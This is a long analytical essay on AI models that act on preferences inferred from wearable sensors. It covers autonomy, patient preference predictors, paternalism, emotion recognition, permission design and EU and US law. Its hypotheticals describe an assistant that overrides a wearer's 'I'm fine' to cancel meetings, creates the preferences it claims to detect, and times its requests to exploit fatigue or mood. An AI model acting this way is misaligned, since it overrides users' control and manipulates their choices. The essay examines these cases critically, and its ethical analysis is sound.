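The detector from the earlier example flagged 260 evenings out of 1,000, but the wearer wanted a change on only 80 of those. Suppose the assistant announces "You need a quieter evening" each time and asks whether it was right. If the wearer agrees with half of the 180 false alarms, the assistant gets 170 yeses, and its estimate of p rises from 0.31 to 0.65. Dimming the lights now appears to be worth 0.95 points each time, but if the wearer was only being agreeable, it is still worth −0.07.

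The announcement might instead make the wearer want a quieter evening. Their answer would then be sincere, but the assistant would have created the preference it claims to have detected. Apart from the moral question of whether this is manipulation, it is a measurement problem, because the assistant's records would look the same as if it had been right from the start.

A false success can also occur when the assistant's action has no effect on the wearer. If the assistant acts when the pulse is unusually high, the pulse will usually fall afterwards, since such readings tend to return to normal by themselves. And if it cancels every meeting it expects the wearer to dislike, its record will never show that any of those predictions were wrong, because the meetings didn't take place.

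### A test free of this effect

To test whether an inference is accurate, researchers would have to record it and hide it from the wearer until the wearer had said how they felt. The detector could run silently for several weeks while an app asked at random times how the wearer felt and whether they wanted anything changed. If the app asked only when the detector raised an alarm, wearers would soon learn that a question meant an alarm. Wearers could agree to all this in advance.

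Testing whether the action helps requires some evenings when the assistant detects stress but does nothing. Suppose it flags 100 evenings and dims the lights on a random 50. If the wearer's pulse falls on 35 of the dimmed evenings and 34 of the others, the dimming did almost nothing, although 35 out of 50 would have looked impressive without the comparison. Wearers can see the dimming, so their ratings could still reflect what they expect. It would help to check later whether they dim the lights themselves when the assistant is off.

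The test of the persuasive chatbot lacked a comparison with a version given the same instructions but another person's signals. If that version persuaded people equally well, the sensors would have contributed at most a reason to change tone.

Random tests are harder to justify for meetings, because a needless cancellation affects other people. An assistant could instead record its prediction, leave the meeting in the calendar, and ask the wearer the next day whether they were glad they went. If they were usually glad when it had predicted they would rather stay at home, developers could find the error before the assistant had cancelled anything.

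## Whether a correct guess respects a person's autonomy

Suppose the smartwatch assistant infers that its wearer would rather skip tonight's meeting, cancels it without asking, and is right. The wearer might still object, as the students did when an agent sent their email without a preview, but whether anyone wronged the wearer depends on what it takes to respect autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life. On one view, the assistant respected the wearer's autonomy because the evening went as they would have wanted. On another, it did not, because the decision belonged to the wearer, who neither made it nor authorized anyone else to.

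### Values and control

In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan distinguishes two concerns, authenticity and sovereignty. An outcome is authentic if it fits a person's deep commitments, such as firm beliefs and important aims. Sovereignty is a person's control over the choices that are properly their own.

Schwan uses two pairs of cases to separate respecting a person's deep commitments from respecting their choices. In the first, Pat and Chris both arrive at a hospital unconscious and need a blood transfusion to live. Pat would agree to it, but Chris is a Christian Scientist and would refuse. Schwan thinks the doctors should treat Pat and not Chris, although neither has said anything. In the second, Sally and Hugo are both on low-carb diets, and a colleague texts to offer each of them a salad or a sandwich. Sally asks for the salad and Hugo for the sandwich. Schwan thinks the colleague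 should bring Hugo the sandwich even if his deep commitments are the same as Sally's, because lunch is his to choose.

People who put authenticity first can point to Pat and Chris. Neither exercised any control, yet it clearly matters whether the doctors act on the right values. Choosing is also an unreliable way to get the life one wants. A wearer who has resolved to spend evenings with their children may keep accepting meetings out of habit. An assistant that protected those evenings would bring the wearer's life closer to their values than their own choices did. On this view, choosing is valuable mainly as a way of living by one's values, so a method that does this better should be welcome.

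People who put sovereignty first can reply that some acts count only if the right person performs them. If software could predict every citizen's vote, it could produce the correct election result, but nobody would have voted. Choosing also lets people act out of character or change their minds. A system that relied on Hugo's commitments would have brought him the salad. One that correctly predicted the sandwich would have given him what he wanted, but he still would not have chosen it himself.

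An assistant that acts on an inferred preference assumes that the wearer would have agreed if asked. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) considers two objections to relying on such hypothetical consent. The first is that consent is a power, which has no effect unless someone uses it, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. The second is that hypothetical consent may add nothing to the justification. If an unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

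Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can matter despite these objections, especially when it reflects someone's deep commitments, because it helps keep their life from becoming alien to them. But he thinks hypothetical consent cannot satisfy the concern for sovereignty.

Few people have deep commitments about the brightness of a lamp, so an everyday assistant that guesses it correctly does little for the user's authenticity. Respecting the user's autonomy then mostly means respecting their control, which they lose when the assistant acts without asking. But losing control of one lamp for a few minutes is a small loss. Enoch later wrote that the more control people have over their lives, the more autonomous those lives are, which makes autonomy a matter of degree.

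### Predicting what patients would choose

Philosophers have developed both views furthest in a debate about patients who are too ill to decide and have left no instructions. Relatives usually have to guess what the patient would want, and they guess wrong in about a third of cases, according to a review cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age, sex and religion.

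Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, imagines a use of patient preference predictors that nobody advocates. A patient has signed an advance directive (instructions for future care) that refuses palliative care in certain circumstances. When those circumstances arise, the hospital provides the care anyway, because 99.94 percent of people with the same demographic profile would want it. Sharadin asks what the patient could complain about. The complaint can't be that they will probably get the wrong treatment, because people sometimes misjudge their own preferences, and a sufficiently accurate prediction would be more reliable than the directive.

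Sharadin compares the case to a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and one company runs 99 percent of the blue buses in her city. Most American courts would not hold the company liable on that statistic alone. One explanation is that such reasoning violates autonomy by treating people's choices as products of the group they belong to. Sharadin is inclined to doubt this. He describes a dinner guest who brings wine because the host listens to public radio and such listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. The guest isn't assuming that listening to public radio determines the host's taste. The host might feel insulted, but the guest can clear this up by explaining that he only wanted to bring something she would like.

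This example answers the charge of stereotyping but not the objection from sovereignty, because the host had not asked for anything. If she had asked for ale and the guest had brought wine because statistics suggested she would prefer it, explaining this would only have made it worse. Like a host who asks for ale, the patient who signed the directive had made a request. Sharadin responds by stipulating that the patient wrote the directive only to get the treatment they preferred. He considers it odd to want one's instructions followed regardless of whether they achieve this.

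But people who value sovereignty would deny that a directive is only a means to the right treatment. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who signs one makes a decision as well as providing evidence of a preference. Better evidence can correct an estimate of what the person prefers without undoing that decision.

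The philosopher Stephen John has raised a different objection. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong version of it, according to which decisions for patients should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patients would have considered. A prediction based on a patient being 34 and single fails this test, because few patients would refuse a treatment for those reasons.

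Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalized predictor, a large language model trained on material such as the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. Doctors and relatives could consult this "digital psychological twin." They also argue that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. If a relative correctly reports what a patient wanted, doctors don't first require the relative to understand why. This is a fair reply to the demand that a predictor understand the patient's reasons. But a relative can repeat what the patient said, whereas a model's prediction may concern something the patient never discussed.

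Patients may also care how others work out what they want. Earp and colleagues credit this objection to the philosopher Jakob Thrane Mainz's work on the original predictor. Someone might not want doctors to infer their wishes from social media posts, even if the inference is correct. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude such sources or refuse the tool altogether. Preferences about the method can depend on how well each method works. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want.

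Another difficulty is that the model's developer has to select the inputs and decide how to weigh them. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that there may be several reasonable ways to do this. If two reasonable models disagreed about a patient, the developer's choice between them would determine what counted as the patient's preference.

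The two sides have since come to agree on more. Funer and Hempeler quote Earp and colleagues as accepting that respect for autonomy is "not simply reducible to mere preference satisfaction". Both sides now rank a patient's explicit instructions above presumed wishes, and presumed wishes above other people's judgement of what is best. They disagree more about what to build. Funer and Hempeler want AI developers to put at least as much effort as they put into predicting wishes into helping people discuss and record them while they can.

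Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that decades of campaigns have failed to get most people to write directives. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. An early prototype of a personalized predictor has been up to 70.6 percent accurate, about the same as relatives. These are good reasons to develop a fallback for patients who left no instructions, but they do not show that a prediction is as good as the patient's own decision.

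In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements in a patient's messages and other records and show them word for word, with their date and context. Marchegiani argues that if the records show what the patient wanted, relatives should read them directly. If they don't, a language model will fill the gap with what is typical of other people, possibly in the patient's own style. This argument is slightly oversimplified, because a model might combine many weak clues that nobody would notice one by one. But relatives can judge whether a quoted remark was a joke, which they can't do if they see only a prediction.

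In their reply, Earp and colleagues mention that the predictor could also draft an advance directive, which the person would correct and approve while still able to. The prediction would then help the person decide. A smartwatch assistant could similarly help its wearer decide whether to cancel a Thursday meeting by showing them a note they wrote last month about keeping Thursdays free, next to a cancel button.

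### Most users can answer

A smartwatch can usually prompt its wearer for a preference, but an unconscious patient can't give one. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes the standard approach in medicine, in which adults decide for themselves while they can, and others ask what they would have chosen only after they lose that ability. A patient preference predictor is therefore an alternative to relatives' guesses and may be useful even if it is only as accurate as they are, whereas a smartwatch assistant's guess is an alternative to the wearer's own answer.

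For an unconscious patient who left no instructions, acting on a well-supported estimate of their values may be the most anyone can do to respect their autonomy. The wearer of a sensor can simply be asked, which lets them both make the decision themselves (sovereignty) and have it reflect their values (authenticity). Schwan argues that people who are able to make a decision tend to choose in line with their deep commitments, so doing what they say usually serves both concerns. The debate about unconscious patients therefore supports prediction as a second-best option, which is a weak argument for using it on people who can speak for themselves.

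Stress alone does not put a wearer in the position of a patient who lacks decision-making capacity. In medical ethics, that capacity is the ability to understand the relevant information, appreciate one's situation, reason about the options and communicate a choice. A person who dreads a meeting can still do all of this. A sleeping wearer is more like the patient, but could have answered the question before going to bed, just as insulin pump users agree to a glucose target in advance.

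Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. They give the example of someone whose extreme fear of needles had always kept them from accepting intravenous drugs. It seems reasonable not to let that fear decide the treatment when the patient is unconscious. But the same principle would be dangerous if designers applied it to people who can answer, because an assistant could then override any choice it classified as fearful or weak-willed. The wearer who insists on keeping a meeting may well be too eager to please a manager, but they are still entitled to go.

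### When acting for someone is paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Paternalism* gives three conditions for paternalism: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote the other's interests, values or good. For an assistant, the relevant beliefs are those of its designers.

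In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg distinguishes hard from soft paternalism. Hard paternalism protects competent adults from the consequences of even their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a dangerous choice is not substantially voluntary, for instance because the person is misinformed or confused, or when a brief interference is needed to find out whether it is voluntary.

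Enoch adapts an example from John Stuart Mill in which someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. Holding them back is soft paternalism if they don't know about the danger, and hard paternalism if they know and still want to cross. Feinberg doubted whether soft paternalism was really paternalism, since it protects people from something they have not truly chosen.

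When the wearer has said nothing, an assistant that dims the lights barely interferes with their liberty if they can easily turn them up again, so it is hard to call this paternalism. Cancelling a meeting does interfere, because it removes an option they had. If designers built the assistant to cancel meetings because they think stressed people need rest, the cancellation is paternalistic. It is soft paternalism only if the wearer's plan to attend was not really voluntary, and a raised pulse doesn't show that.

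It is less clear whether the assistant is acting paternalistically if its designers only wanted it to carry out what the wearer would have chosen. Dworkin's third condition is broad enough to cover this, since the designers are still trying to promote the wearer's interests. But the assistant is more like a secretary exceeding their authority than a parent overruling a child. The wearer can object in both cases, so an action can be unacceptable without being paternalistic. A company whose assistant acts mainly to increase usage isn't being paternalistic either, because it isn't acting for the wearer's good, but its conduct may be worse than paternalism.

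The second wearer says "I'm fine, carry on" while the watch detects signs of distress. If the wearer knows what they are doing and the assistant cancels the meeting for their own good, this is hard paternalism. That is true even if the wearer really is distressed, because a distressed person can still voluntarily decide to attend. The case resembles Sharadin's hospital, which overrode a written instruction because of a statistic.

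Soft paternalism would at most allow a brief check. The assistant could mention the high reading and ask whether the wearer still wants to go. If they do, it has no further reason to interfere unless something suggests that they can't make the decision, and a signal that they feel bad isn't enough to suggest that. A glucose sensor might provide better evidence, since very low blood sugar can make people confused, including about whether they are fine. A wearer in that state is more like the person at the bridge.

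The third wearer has told the assistant to manage the lights and not to ask about them. Dimming the lights is not paternalistic, because the wearer has consented. It also satisfies the demand for sovereignty, which requires only that the wearer make decisions or authorize the assistant to make them. If the assistant keeps asking, it ignores the wearer's choice not to be asked.

### Choosing not to choose

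The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this argument more generally in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014). Many people would rather leave some decisions to others they trust, because deciding takes time and effort. If an institution makes them choose anyway because it thinks choosing is good for them, it overrides their wishes, which Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. An assistant's designers would be practicing it if they made the assistant ask about the lights every evening, despite the third wearer's instruction, because they believed people should stay in control of their homes.

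One reply is that an assistant can have reasons to ask that aren't paternalistic towards the wearer. It may ask about a meeting to protect the colleagues who plan to attend, or because it is unclear whether "don't ask me" covers meetings as well as lights. A question the wearer can ignore without consequences also interferes much less than a screen that stays locked until they answer.

A more serious problem is how an assistant would know that someone does not want to choose. Sunstein counts people as not wanting to choose if they would decline to do so if asked, which again relies on hypothetical consent, this time about who decides. Suppose a wearer ignores ten prompts and the assistant concludes that they don't want to be asked. It has inferred a second preference to justify acting on the first, and the wearer has confirmed neither. Earp and colleagues' personalized predictor would have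 the same problem, since it is meant to predict how patients want others to make decisions for them.

People who value sovereignty can accept Sunstein's argument when a person has asked to be left alone, but not when software has only predicted the request. The assistant can easily resolve this disagreement in practice by asking once whether the wearer wants further questions about the lights. That takes a few seconds, and the assistant no longer has to infer whether the wearer wants to be asked.

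### Final authority over one's own feelings

When the second wearer said "I'm fine", they also made a claim about their feelings. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, an essay by an emotion AI researcher, defends "affective sovereignty", the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions. The author had met a job candidate whose recorded interview got a low automated score for enthusiasm. The candidate said she had been nervous and that restraint was a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score.

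People can be wrong about their feelings, as research on introspection suggests and the essay accepts. A man who shouts that he isn't angry may well be angry, and his friends are free to think so. Affective sovereignty is therefore more convincing as a limit on what others may do with their interpretation of a person's emotions than as a claim that the person's own description is always true. The employer could believe that the candidate lacked enthusiasm, but should have let her dispute the score before using it against her.

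A person can also be wrong about their own state without losing the right to decide what happens next. Schwan describes Dilara, a fictional patient with moderate dementia who refuses dialysis because she wants her blood to stay in her body. She does not understand the treatment, and doctors may have stronger reasons to give it to her, but Schwan argues that her refusal still counts as a reason against it. If so, a healthy person who underestimates their own stress has certainly not lost the right to attend a meeting.

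*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 German physicians about preference prediction. One physician raised a similar objection, that "irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate" and that a program predicting preferences would not take this into account.

The right to decide has limits when other people are at risk. A driver whose eyes are closing may sincerely claim to be wide awake, but passengers could be hurt if the claim is false. Intervening to protect the passengers would not be paternalistic, because it would fall under Mill's principle that power over people against their will is justified only to prevent harm to others. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) describes this principle as almost axiomatic in bioethics.

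The essay on affective sovereignty also describes an attempt to build the idea into software. The system tries to minimize a total risk with three parts:

risk = prediction error + cost of contradicting the user + penalty for manipulation

When the system is uncertain, or when an action would violate the user's stated preferences, it asks instead of deciding. In a simulation, the system contradicted the user's self-report 14.1 percent of the time with this rule, compared with 32.4 percent without it. It left about 70 percent of decisions to the user, which the author considers a sign of respect.

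The simulation involved no real users. Deferring so often could also explain the improvement. If a system randomly deferred 70 percent of its decisions, the share of all decisions that contradicted the user would fall from 32.4 to 9.7 percent, even if its guesses were no more accurate. The 14.1 percent figure is therefore evidence of more accurate guesses only if it excludes the deferred decisions.

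The formula also penalizes disagreement, which is not always disrespectful. If a watch displays a high pulse after its wearer says "I'm fine", the wearer can use or ignore that information, although people tend to defer to such readings. If the watch cancels the wearer's meeting instead, it takes the decision away from them. A system designed to protect sovereignty should penalize the cancellation much more heavily than the reading.

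### From knowing too little to knowing too much

Better sensors would reduce mistaken guesses, but Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that they could also lead to systems that restrict autonomy. She takes autonomy to depend on considering whether an action fits one's values and goals, and people use their emotions to do this. A system that could recognize emotions accurately and predict the behaviour that follows could also influence those emotions, and so interfere with the person's deliberation.

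Farina accepts some forms of influence. A friend who knows that someone wants to exercise more can openly invite them for a morning run. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago makes Othello jealous with lies and conceals his reasons. Farina counts influence as manipulation when it wrongs people by keeping them from knowing the reasons behind it, whether through carelessness or intent. By this standard, an assistant that openly dims the lights at its wearer's request is like the friend, but one that dims them to make the wearer more receptive to an advertisement is like Iago, even if the wearer enjoys the softer light.

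The argument shows only what accurate systems could do. Manipulation may not require accuracy, since the chatbot with access to people's pulse and pupils seemed more persuasive although nobody had shown that it read these signals correctly. But accuracy would make manipulation more efficient, because the system could check whether it had produced the intended emotion and try again if not.

Steinert and Friedrich (2019), in *Wired Emotions*, describe a system researchers have built that estimates a person's emotional state from brain activity and plays music to change it, for example from excited to calm. They suggest considering a veto for users, who should at least be able to understand what the system does and why. A veto is valuable, but a system that calms people could also reduce the irritation that would have led them to use the veto. Letting users set limits before the system starts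 to influence their mood would therefore help.

Accurate emotion recognition could even undermine asking for permission. If an assistant can tell when its wearer is tired and agreeable, it can wait until then to request something they would refuse in the morning. The wearer would still press "yes", so the decision would formally be theirs. Designers could prevent this by having the assistant ask important questions only at times the wearer chose in advance.

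## What permission and the law require

A wearer who tells the smartwatch assistant to manage the lights without asking gives it standing permission, or advance authorization for a kind of action. In the decision rule used earlier, permission removes r, the penalty for acting unasked. With r at 1 and a probability of 0.90, asking about the lights was better than dimming them unasked. With permission, dimming them is worth 0.90 points more than asking. If setting up the permission takes 5 points of effort, the total gain exceeds that effort by the sixth such evening.

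Even with permission to change the lights, the assistant should leave them alone if its guess has only a 0.31 probability of being right, because permission does not make the guess more accurate.

### What makes standing permission valid

A wearer who is asked "Allow the assistant to personalize your home?" cannot know what they would be agreeing to. A more useful permission would read: "If my pulse and skin conductance are high while I am sitting still after 7 p.m., dim the living-room lights by up to 40 percent, at most twice an evening. Stop if I touch the switch." The wearer then knows the signals, the action, the limits and the way to withdraw, and can predict what the assistant will do.

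The wearer should also know how often the assistant guesses wrong. Someone who would welcome an assistant that dims the lights when they need it might refuse one that, like the example detector, is wrong in about seven of every ten alarms.

Withdrawing permission should be as easy as objecting to the action. For the lights, a wearer would naturally use the switch, but touching it may mean "not now" or "never again", so the assistant should ask once which the wearer means. A later refusal overrides an earlier permission. If a wearer has allowed the assistant to cancel meetings on stressful evenings but now says "keep the meeting", the permission does not apply that evening, whatever the watch measures.

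Software could also try to infer what it may do from what people have approved before. Pochampally and colleagues mention this possibility, which would spare users the work of writing rules. But the software could mistake habitual approvals for a permission that nobody meant to give. It would be safer for the assistant to propose the rule it has learned and let the wearer confirm or correct it. Pochampally and colleagues also cite research in which people felt more in control when they started the delegation themselves, while delegation started by the system could provoke resistance.

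### Sensing, inference and action

Someone who buys a watch to track their running has agreed to let it measure their pulse, but not to let software label them anxious, much less cancel their meetings. Sensing, inference and action require separate permissions, which people can reasonably combine in different ways. A wearer who keeps a stress diary wants sensing and inference but no action. A wearer who says "I'm fine" while the watch detects distress may be rejecting only the inference. Someone whose lights dim at nine every evening has agreed to an action that needs no sensing.

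*Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy (Prégent, 2026), gives a reason to require permission for inferring emotions as well as for acting on them. People normally have some control over how much others can read of their feelings. They can hide irritation from a customer or show more enthusiasm than they feel, and an observer who guesses wrong can revise the guess. Software that read emotions reliably would take away this control, even if it did nothing with the result.

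The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has argued against similar claims about street cameras. He sees no inherent reason why a camera would violate privacy if a neighbour watching the street from a window does not. Prégent replies that small improvements can add up to a different practice, as when mobile phones became computers that also make calls. This is plausible, but Prégent assumes "fully functional" emotion recognition, and a watch whose stress score barely matches the wearer's own reports is far from that. The concern still applies to inaccurate software if other people believe it. The job candidate with the low enthusiasm score lost control over how she came across, whether or not the score was right.

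One person's permission also cannot cover everyone a device senses. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 papers on glasses that can record what the wearer sees and hears, as well as eye movements and physiological signals. It lists "proactive assistance under human control" among seven research directions. In practice, the human in control would be the wearer, and the person across the table might not know that the glasses were recording.

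### Controls and where they fail

Even a precise permission leaves room for mistakes, so designers add controls that work before, during or after an action.

| Control | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | A say over the content, recipients and timing | The person approves without reading, or is asleep |
| Delay before execution | A chance to stop a mistake without answering every question | The person misses the notice |
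| Notice afterwards | Knowledge of what happened and why | The harm is already done |
| Undo | A return to the earlier state | Others have read the message or changed their plans |
| Settings per kind of action | A boundary between, say, lights and messages | One action belongs to several kinds |
| Mode without sensing | Reactions that people cannot hide | Old data remain, or clicks reveal the same thing |

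According to Pochampally and colleagues, current AI agents lack several of these controls, so users cannot inspect the planned sequence of actions, set a permission level for each action, or review a structured record of what the agent did and why. The studies of permission prompts showed that some coding agents do have such settings, so the criticism fits general-purpose assistants better.

If the device gives notice and waits before cancelling the meeting, a wearer who misses the notice has in effect approved the cancellation. If a notice is as burdensome as a question, the limit from the earlier example of careless approval applies here too, so the delay is worse than doing nothing once more than about 6 percent of unwanted cancellations get through. A wearer who is often driving or cooking will let more than that through.

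A user can undo a lighting change almost perfectly, but not a cancelled meeting. If the message to colleagues gave stress as the reason, those who read it will still know that after the user restores the meeting. A preview should therefore show the recipients and the stated reason as well as the action.

If the wearer sets permissions by kind of action, their effect depends on how designers define the categories. Cancelling a meeting, for example, both changes the calendar and sends a message to other people. If the wearer has allowed calendar changes but wants to approve messages, the stricter setting should apply. Otherwise the assistant could send any message without approval by attaching it to a calendar change.

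A mode without sensing is the only control in the table that also prevents the inference. It protects people only if they can use it without losing functions they need. If the lights stop working when the pulse sensor is off, the wearer will probably turn it back on, and their permission will be weak evidence of what they want.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Because the definition includes intentions, it might cover an assistant that predicts "wants the meeting cancelled" directly from the user's pulse, even if the assistant never uses a label such as "stressed".

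It is less clear whether a pulse reading counts as biometric data. The EU's privacy law limits that term to data that can uniquely identify someone or confirm their identity. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, but the European Commission's *Recital 14* page reproduces an instruction to interpret the term in light of the privacy law. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a pulse reading from the wrist is not biometric data because it doesn't identify anyone.

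The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) take the broader view. They class a smartwatch as high-risk emotion recognition if it uses measurements such as voice and heart rate to monitor moods and suggest improvements, even if only the wearer sees the results. The draft also warns that such systems have limited reliability and generalize poorly. It is not legally binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

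The definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* on ai-act-law.eu names pain and fatigue, including the fatigue of pilots and drivers. The Commission's draft applies this exclusion to a car that detects drowsiness and then alerts the driver or takes control and stops. A watch that only suggests a walk to cheer someone up is high-risk, because the categories depend on what the software infers and not on how much it does without asking.

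**At work and in education.** Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The ban has applied since February 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls the scope of the definition and the exceptions "not entirely straightforward". The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. They do not cover general wellbeing, so a system that detects burnout or depression at work remains illegal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines* quotes the Commission as also ruling out "general monitoring of stress levels" at work. This suggests that the Commission treats stress as an emotion rather than a physical state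 like fatigue, although stress is not on the Act's list of examples. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

**The duty to inform.** Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organizations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, at the latest on first exposure. The European Commission's guidelines on this duty (2026) give the example of a message, shown before a computer game starts, telling players that the system is recording their faces and capturing their emotions. The notice need not explain why the system is running, so under this rule alone people could learn that a system reads their emotions and still not know that it may cancel their meetings. Giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful system lawful. Failing to give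 it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight, were due to start in August 2026. The European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements for emotion recognition systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The workplace ban and the duty to inform already apply.

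### Health data and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data whether or not a company uses AI. Article 9 gives extra protection to health data, and to biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A pulse reading used only to control the lights does not identify anyone, but it can be health data if it reveals an irregular heartbeat or if software turns it into a record of someone's stress. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can fall under Article 9 even when they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. A company selling a stress-sensing assistant would therefore be wise to get explicit consent, the most obvious legal ground open to it.

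Consent under the GDPR must be informed, specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company must also state the purposes for which it collects data. This gives users some protection when a company moves from measuring signals to acting on them, because someone who agreed to pulse measurements for fitness tracking has not agreed to their use for managing a calendar. The protection is weaker if the stated purpose is as broad as "personalizing your experience", though consent to such a vague purpose may not count as specific.

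Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to regulating what an assistant does with an inference. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, including explicit consent, but even then people can usually demand human review and contest the decision. The article doesn't cover most of an assistant's everyday decisions, such as dimming the lights. It probably doesn't cover cancelling an ordinary meeting either, but it might cover cancelling a job interview.

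### Neural data in US states and at UNESCO

At least four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, with definitions that differ in ways that matter for wearables.

| State | In force | Which data count |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if used for identification |
| California | 2025 | The same measurements for any use, but not inferences from non-neural data |
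| Montana | 2025 | Similar to California, but excluding physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate |
| Connecticut | 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only |

An EEG headset used to infer what its wearer wants would fall under the definitions of neural data in California, Montana and Connecticut. A watch mostly would not, because it measures the pulse, which is an effect of nervous activity rather than the activity itself. Skin conductance is harder to classify because nerves outside the brain and spinal cord control the sweat glands. A company and a regulator could disagree about whether the sensor measures those nerves or only the sweat. Washington's 2023 health privacy law fits watches better because it covers vital signs and health information that a company infers from other data.

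These state laws protect data according to their source. That makes some sense, because brain recordings may eventually reveal things that no other signal does. But a system that labels the wearer as stressed can cancel the same meeting whether the data came from a headset or a watch, and the wearer has the same interest in being asked in both cases.

In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and full transparency, and advises against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or profile employees. The recommendation is not binding, so its effect depends on what governments adopt.

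### A home assistant and an employer's scheduling tool

Under the European Commission's reading, an assistant sold in the EU that dims the lights when it infers stress from a watch is high-risk because it infers emotions from the pulse. The same lamp on a timer would not be high-risk. Being a household appliance would probably not make the assistant high-risk either. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* explains that most smart-home devices serve comfort or convenience and are unlikely to endanger anyone if they fail. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), the Commission likewise expects many such appliances to fall outside the high-risk rules for regulated products.

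The company must already comply with the GDPR, and from December 2027 it must also meet the high-risk requirements. The wearer does not have to inform anyone under the AI Act, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If the assistant also reads the pulse of a partner who wears a second watch, the partner has to rely on the company's privacy notice. A separate rule requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but according to the Commission's page on the transparency rules, it does not cover systems that operate solely in the background. The assistant must therefore identify itself as AI if it chats about the lighting, unless this is already obvious, but not if it only changes the lighting silently.

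A wearer who lets the assistant manage a work calendar may lose the personal exemption, because the Commission's guidelines treat any use connected with a person's job as professional. It is unclear whether the workplace ban would then cover an assistant that an employee chose freely and whose readings the employer never sees. The ban is worded broadly enough that it might, but it is presumably meant mainly to address employers' power over workers.

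If an employer's tool infers from a watch that an employee is stressed and moves their deadlines, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work applies, even if the employee agreed to the new schedule and likes it. A tool that detects only fatigue and takes a tired driver off a night shift is not an emotion recognition system, but it would probably still be high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or characteristics. The employer could rarely rely on consent under the GDPR, since employees may fear the consequences of refusing, and would need another legal basis for using health data. If the change cost the driver a night's pay, it might also count as an automated decision that significantly affects them.

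### Acting on a lawful inference

None of these rules settles whether a system that has lawfully inferred what someone wants must ask before acting on it. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, but not that they approve each action. The GDPR restricts automated decisions only when the effects are significant. A company could meet every requirement, obtain consent for "automatic adjustments based on your wellbeing", and let the assistant cancel a user's dinner with friends without asking.

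Requiring confirmation for every action would add to approval fatigue and ignore the wishes of wearers who have asked not to be prompted. A narrower rule could instead require separate permission for actions that send messages to other people, spend money or cannot be undone. The evidence on regret somewhat supports such a rule, though it comes mostly from small studies of other kinds of software.

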